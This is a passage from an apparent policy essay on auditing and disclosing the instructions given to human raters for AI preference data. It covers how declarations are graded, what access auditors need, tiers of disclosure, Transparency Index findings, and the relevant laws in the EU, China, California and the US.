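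| Contradicted | A hash is missing from the register, or a screen capture, file or rater's copy contains an instruction that the register lacks | No attestation for the affected comparisons. The developer preserves the evidence, finds out who made the change, and drops or relabels the data. The auditor also checks whatever else that person could edit |

Inferred rules and sudden changes should never lead to a grade of "contradicted" without other evidence. They show that the declared text doesn't fully explain the raters' choices, which is also true to some degree of most datasets whose instructions were declared honestly. An auditor who accused a vendor because of a regression coefficient alone would sometimes be wrong, and developers would soon stop cooperating.

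A contradicted declaration doesn't prove bad intent. The cause may be a rater's browser that kept showing version 4.0 after March 9. The developer can correct the register, note the cause and count the affected comparisons. The grade describes the accuracy of the declaration, and investigators then have to determine whether anyone acted dishonestly.

An "unexplained" grade can also become permanent. If the raters have left and the vendor has deleted its files, the auditor may never learn why choices about the chief executive changed. The developer then has to decide whether the 500 comparisons are worth keeping despite the doubt. Here they clearly aren't, but the decision would be harder if the unexplained change affected half of all political prompts.

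### The access these tests need

For an audit of rater instructions, the access to training processes that Brundage and colleagues propose would have to cover individual comparisons, since none of the four steps works on a summary of the dataset. The steps need different parts of each record:

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Matching hashes | Hashes, dates, vendors and languages for every record, plus the register and the list of records used in training |
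| Sampling | A free choice of records and raters, with a way to contact the raters |
| Inferring rules | The full text of prompts and answers, with the choices |
| Finding changes | The same text, with dates, rater codes and the model behind each answer |

Matching hashes reveals very little, so a developer has few grounds to refuse the check. Inferring rules from the preference data is much more intrusive because it exposes prompts that may come from real users and answers that may come from unreleased models. The auditor can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and taking away only the results.

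The software has to run there too. Movva and colleagues used a commercial service to convert answers to numbers, and doing the same here would mean sending confidential text to another company. They got very similar features when they repeated the work on HH-RLHF with a model that anyone can download. Computing time isn't much of an obstacle either. At the speed Song and colleagues reported, scoring 100,000 comparisons would take about six hours on one chip, not counting the second model's review of the flagged pairs.

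A developer might offer to run the scripts itself and send the auditor the results. This would fit the lower levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, and would catch honest mistakes in the register. But an insider who can make the labeling software record a false hash may also be able to alter the results, so the auditor should at least rerun the scripts on a random sample of the data.

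The studies of inferred rules all used public or artificial data, where researchers could read every comparison. They don't report how well the methods work on a frontier developer's private data, or how often the methods would detect a real change to a guideline. A developer could test this by planting harmless unregistered rules, such as a preference for answers that mention a particular colour, in a small batch, seeing whether the auditor finds them, and then discarding the batch. The auditor could report the share of planted rules detected, which would give readers of the attestation some idea of how much to trust a clean result.

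## Deciding who may read the guidelines

An auditor has to read the full instruction set to check a declaration against the data. Whether anyone else may read it is a separate decision, which determines how much outsiders can notice for themselves.

### Four levels of disclosure

A developer can choose among four levels of openness:

1. Publish the full text of every version.
2. Publish a summary, and show auditors the full text.
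3. Show auditors the full text, and publish only their attestation.
4. Publish a hash of each version, and show nobody the text.

The invented sentence about praising the chief executive shows how the levels differ. Someone might secretly add it to the file that raters open, or a manager might approve and register it. Someone might also replace the stored text afterwards to hide the sentence.

| Level | Who could notice a quiet edit | Who could notice a slanted rule that a manager approved | Who could notice a later replacement |
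|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Any rater, or anyone with a rater's copy | Any reader | Anyone who saved the earlier version |
| Public summary, text for auditors | The auditor | The auditor, and the public if the summary mentions the rule | The auditor |
| Text for auditors only | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Public hash, no text | A rater whose receipt lists a different hash | Nobody | Anyone who later obtains the text and its salt |

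Published guidelines reach readers who know things an auditor doesn't. An auditor in California could easily miss that a rule on a territorial dispute uses one side's name for the territory, but readers on the other side would probably spot it within a day. These readers would still see only the published files, so they would miss a slant in the answer key or the chat room.

A summary can mislead by leaving things out. For example, "Raters treat company leaders fairly" would be a plausible summary of the sentence about the chief executive. The auditor should therefore sign the summary as well as the declaration. The summary should also list every person, company, party and country that the instructions name. A rule with a narrow slant usually has to name whoever it favours, so the list would often expose the slant even if the rule stayed private. The list would miss a rule that described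 the beneficiary without naming them.

If only auditors see the guidelines, the public depends on the judgment of one firm, which the developer probably pays. Two auditors might disagree about whether a rule on "fair treatment" is slanted, and the public would not know the rule was open to dispute.

A hash is mainly useful later, if a text comes out through a court case or a leak and someone needs to check whether it matches the one the developer registered. A developer can add a hash to any of the other levels, but a hash alone barely counts as a declaration.

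The public has its strongest claim to read the text when a developer says that its raters speak for the public.

### What developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), revises most of the indicators but still includes one on labeling instructions. A company earns the point if it discloses what instructions it gives to each of its five largest sources of human-generated data.

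At least four of the 13 companies scored zero on this indicator. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on all 12 indicators about acquiring data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the index, lists "Not disclosed" for the o3 model.

Three companies earned the point without publishing any text that raters worked from:

- AI21 Labs described the qualities its staff look for, including political bias, toxicity, consistency and accuracy. The scorers acknowledged in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* that the company had not given the exact instructions, but accepted the summary because it was detailed.
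- Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said that annotators ranked answers by helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with what the user wanted. They also got "detailed onboarding" and feedback on early rounds. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* gives the size of the company's alignment data as 20 million pairs, so a few sentences stand in for the instructions behind a very large dataset.
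- IBM said it had acquired no new human-generated data, so it had no instructions to disclose.

The other six companies earned between two and four of the 12 points for data acquisition, and these totals don't show whether the point for instructions was among them.

A developer could get a perfect score without declaring all the instructions its raters received. If a vendor manages the raters, the indicator covers what the developer told the vendor, but not the vendor's own summaries and extra rules. The indicators on human data also cover only data acquired specifically to build the model. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists Scale among the firms from which IBM licenses data. If any of that data contains human judgments, people made them under somebody's instructions, and the indicator doesn't cover those instructions.

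The average score on the whole index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall probably reflects stricter questions, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also withdrew information they had published, and fewer took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

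Public ranking seems to put little pressure on the largest developers. The five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

IBM already lets an outside auditor, Schellman, see its training data as part of certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. IBM publishes the datasets' names and locations but doesn't distribute the data, partly because of licensing restrictions. The AI company Writer lets no outsider see its training data, citing confidentiality, security and the proprietary nature of its models. IBM's example shows that a developer can let an auditor see licensed data, although IBM had no current rater guidelines to share.

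### Why a public behavior specification is a different text

Developers publish much more about how their models should behave than about how they got the training data. On average, companies in the index earned 67% of the points for model behavior policy and 31% for data acquisition. OpenAI earned 75% and 8%, and Anthropic earned 100% and 25%.

In February 2023, after complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI published the part of its reviewer guidelines on political and controversial topics. The published part told reviewers not to favour any political group. Outsiders could judge these rules as they stood then, but they couldn't tell what the rest of the guidelines said or how this part later changed.

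In May 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, a much longer document on how its models should behave, and has since revised it. OpenAI said it would use the Spec as guidelines for the people doing RLHF. It added that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from earlier guidelines. The first version was therefore not the set of guidelines used to produce the existing training data.

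Rater guidelines would differ from the model's specification even in a company that tried hard to keep them consistent. A specification describes a good answer, but a rater often has to choose between two bad ones. If the specification says the model should stay neutral on abortion and both answers take a side, the rater needs a rule about which failure is worse. Raters also need to know things that no specification would contain, such as what to do with a prompt in a language they can't read.

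Guidelines may also contain temporary corrections for the current model's faults, such as a rule against padding. That rule could look too strict in a specification, and the developer would drop it once the model stopped padding its answers. A mismatch between the guidelines and the specification is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

An auditor can ask the developer to match each rule in the guideline to the passage of the specification it serves, and to explain every rule that serves none. The developer could easily explain the rule against padding but would have difficulty explaining the sentence about the chief executive.

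### Google's search rater guidelines

Google employs raters through vendors to judge the quality of its search results. It tried to keep their guidelines private. The guidelines leaked continually until Google began publishing them, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google released a shortened version in 2013 and the full text, about 160 pages, in November 2015. It has published revised versions since.

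Outsiders can compare these versions without an inside source. In December 2022, for instance, Google told raters to consider whether a page's author had first-hand experience of the subject, in addition to expertise, authority and trustworthiness. Anyone could read and argue about the new wording, and people who make a living from search rankings did so at length. In the dispute over Apple's revisions, by contrast, reporters with leaked copies couldn't agree on which topics were new.

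The precedent also shows that a company can publish a long rater guideline for a decade and continue to use it. Google says that search ratings help it evaluate changes to its systems and don't directly affect how any page ranks, so a website owner who studies the guideline gains little direct control over rankings. The comparison with AI training is imperfect because in RLHF the ratings train the model. The guideline's wording therefore matters more, and there may be more to gain from exploiting it.

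Google's public document is only a guideline and leaves out the rest of the instruction set. Google was open about search but not about the Gemini rule on skipping prompts, which became public through a press report.

### What the law requires

No law discussed here requires a developer to publish its rater guidelines. China's rules come closest to requiring a declaration, but it would go to the government rather than the public.

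| Law or guidance | What it covers that bears on labeling | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Labeling rules, quality checks and training for labelers | Regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | How the developer trained the model, and how it obtained and selected the data | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
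| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Labelling procedures" | Authorities |
| California's AB 2013 | "The types of labels used" | The public |
| US federal guidance on unbiased AI | Specifications, evaluations and similar documents | Agencies buying AI |

Article 8 of China's 2023 measures requires providers that label data during development to write labeling rules that are, in translation, "clear, specific and workable". Providers must also check samples of the labels and train the people who make them. Under Article 19, they must explain their labeling rules to regulators who inspect the service. The other laws don't require providers to disclose the rules themselves. The Chinese measures don't mention a version history or a link between each label and the rules in force.

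The rules must also comply with the rest of the measures, including Article 4, which requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A regulator can therefore use disclosure to enforce a slant as well as detect one. An auditor independent of both the developer and the government would provide a different kind of check.

China's 2025 national standard on the security of data annotation, GB/T 45674, sets security requirements for labeling tools, labeling rules, labelers and the checks on their work. It doesn't require developers to publish their labeling rules. It is a recommended standard, so it binds a developer only if some other rule or a contract refers to it.

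Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the contents, including training methods, key design choices, and how the provider obtained and selected its data. It doesn't mention rater guidelines. A regulator could reasonably argue that they belong under training methods, but a developer could reasonably respond with a one-paragraph summary instead of the guidelines themselves.

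The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, is slightly more specific. Its documentation form covers the methods and resources used to annotate data, but a developer could satisfy it by describing the guidelines without including their text. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

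Article 53 also obliges providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Guidelines are instructions for the people who make training data and are not usually part of that content, so this duty doesn't clearly cover the guidelines. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require documentation of labelling procedures, but they don't yet apply. They concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and would not usually cover an ordinary chatbot.

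California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI. If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe "the types of labels used". The law does not mention guidelines, so a developer could meet this requirement by stating that people marked which of two answers was better, without revealing how it told them to decide.

The disclosure that Apple (2026) posted to meet its legal obligation reveals far less about its instructions to raters than the leaked guideline does. Its summary covers all of the company's generative AI. It says that some labels are "manually added by a human reviewer", and gives image captions and transcriptions as examples of labels. It contains no rater guideline and doesn't mention comparisons between answers, although Apple's 2024 technical report described a reward model trained on them.

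A July 2025 US executive order set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy: they should seek the truth and be ideologically neutral. Developers are not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". The White House budget office followed with guidance to agencies in December 2025, and the minimum documentation it requires includes model cards and acceptable-use policies but not rater guidelines.

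This omission is odd because the guidelines would be some of the best available evidence of intent. A vendor could disclose a neutral system prompt while its raters followed a rule that favoured one party. An agency could ask for the guidelines as "other relevant documentation", but the order doesn't require it to.

### The case for secrecy, and some replies

Developers have several reasons to keep their guidelines private, and some of them are good.

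**Trade secrets.** A good guideline contains what a developer has learned from expensive mistakes, and a rival could quickly copy it. Companies strongly oppose even much less detailed disclosures on these grounds. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, claiming that the law would expose its trade secrets and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment.

Guidelines are hard to keep secret because thousands of raters already read them, and many of those raters work for several developers in turn. According to Search Engine Roundtable, version 3.1 of Apple's guideline was on the open web for some time before the press covered version 3.3. In US law, a trade secret loses its protection if its owner doesn't take reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company whose vendor shares guidelines through open links may have a weak claim.

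Still, guidelines that have leaked to a few people are worth more to the company than guidelines posted on its website. That value falls with time, because rules written for one model's faults soon become obsolete. The company therefore has a reason to delay publishing some rules, but it is a weak one for withholding them from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

Publishing the guideline would not help raters cheat, because they already have it. But answer keys and reviewers' rules for catching cheating have to stay hidden from raters.

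Publishing the guidelines could help people get around refusals. A user who read Surge's rule on questions about breaking into office buildings, for example, could easily work out how to rephrase a refused request. Users also find such gaps by trial and error and share them, so publication would save them some time. That matters little for burglary but much more for biological weapons.

Security is often a weaker reason for withholding guidelines than it sounds. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, disclose how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues judge that companies can do this in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security. A company can likewise state a rule about refusing weapons questions in general terms and leave out the borderline cases.

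**Harmful examples.** Guidelines may have to include a racist joke or dangerous instructions so that raters can recognise such material. The public doesn't need to see these examples. But examples can be biased, so the developer should replace each one it removes with a short description and keep any names from the example on the published list of names. The auditor can compare the descriptions with the originals.

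Publishing the guidelines can expose a company to political attacks. A guideline with hundreds of rules will contain a few that look terrible out of context. A campaigner could quote the instruction to accept a slur in a translation task and leave out that the user had supplied the text. Governments can attack too, and a company that hopes to sell to federal agencies might worry about losing a contract over a sentence on discrimination.

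The hardest objection to answer is that publishing the guidelines can change them. Lawyers may replace a precise rule with a vague one that nobody can quote against the company. Team leads then have to explain the vague rule in the chat room, so the real instruction ends up where records are worse. Raters would receive less consistent guidance, even though the public text would look better.

But secrecy also causes political problems. A company can remove a rule under pressure without anyone outside noticing, and it can't prove that it hasn't. Apple could only deny the claims about its revisions. If it had published both versions with the reason for each change, critics could still have quoted a sentence unfairly, but readers could have checked the context.

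### A tiered scheme

Since these objections concern different parts of the instruction set, the developer doesn't need one level of disclosure for everything. It could divide the material like this:

| Part of the instruction set | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Rules on politics, named people and companies, and the developer itself | Full text of each version when it takes effect |
| Other rules in the guideline | A summary at once, and the full text after a year |
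| Harmful examples and borderline cases on dangerous subjects | A short description of each |
| Answer keys and reviewers' rules for catching cheating | That they exist, and when they changed |
| Chat logs and feedback to individual raters | Rulings that apply to everyone, with names removed |

The auditor sees the full guidelines, and the developer publishes a hash of every version. The one-year delay before the public can read them is a judgment call. A shorter delay would reveal more to rivals, and a longer one would leave the public reading rules for models that few people still use.

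This scheme fully meets the objections about harmful examples and entry tests, because that material stays with the auditor. It largely meets the objection about trade secrets, since most of the technical advice would be a year old before rivals could read it. It only partly meets the objection about users, because they would still learn the refusal rules in outline.

It does little about political attacks. The developer would immediately publish the rules most likely to provoke them, because an insider or executive has the most to gain from slanting those rules. A developer that can't accept this could show these rules only to auditors, but then the attestation should say so prominently. Otherwise readers may assume they have seen the politically sensitive rules when they have seen only a summary.

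The division also creates a loophole. An insider could hide the sentence about the chief executive by filing it as a borderline case on a dangerous subject. The developer should therefore record each passage's level in the version register, with a reason for anything it withholds, and the auditor should approve the classification. The attestation can then include the amount withheld. Readers learn much more from "The developer withheld 6,000 of 40,000 words, almost all of them harmful examples" than from "some material is confidential".

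The auditor can also check whether publication is leading the developer to remove detail from the written guidelines. If a rule on elections is shortened just before publication and the number of rulings on elections in the clarification tracker then doubles, the detail has probably moved to the tracker. If raters start to agree less often on the topic, that would suggest the detail has been lost altogether. In either case, the developer could restore the precise wording and publish the reason for it alongside.
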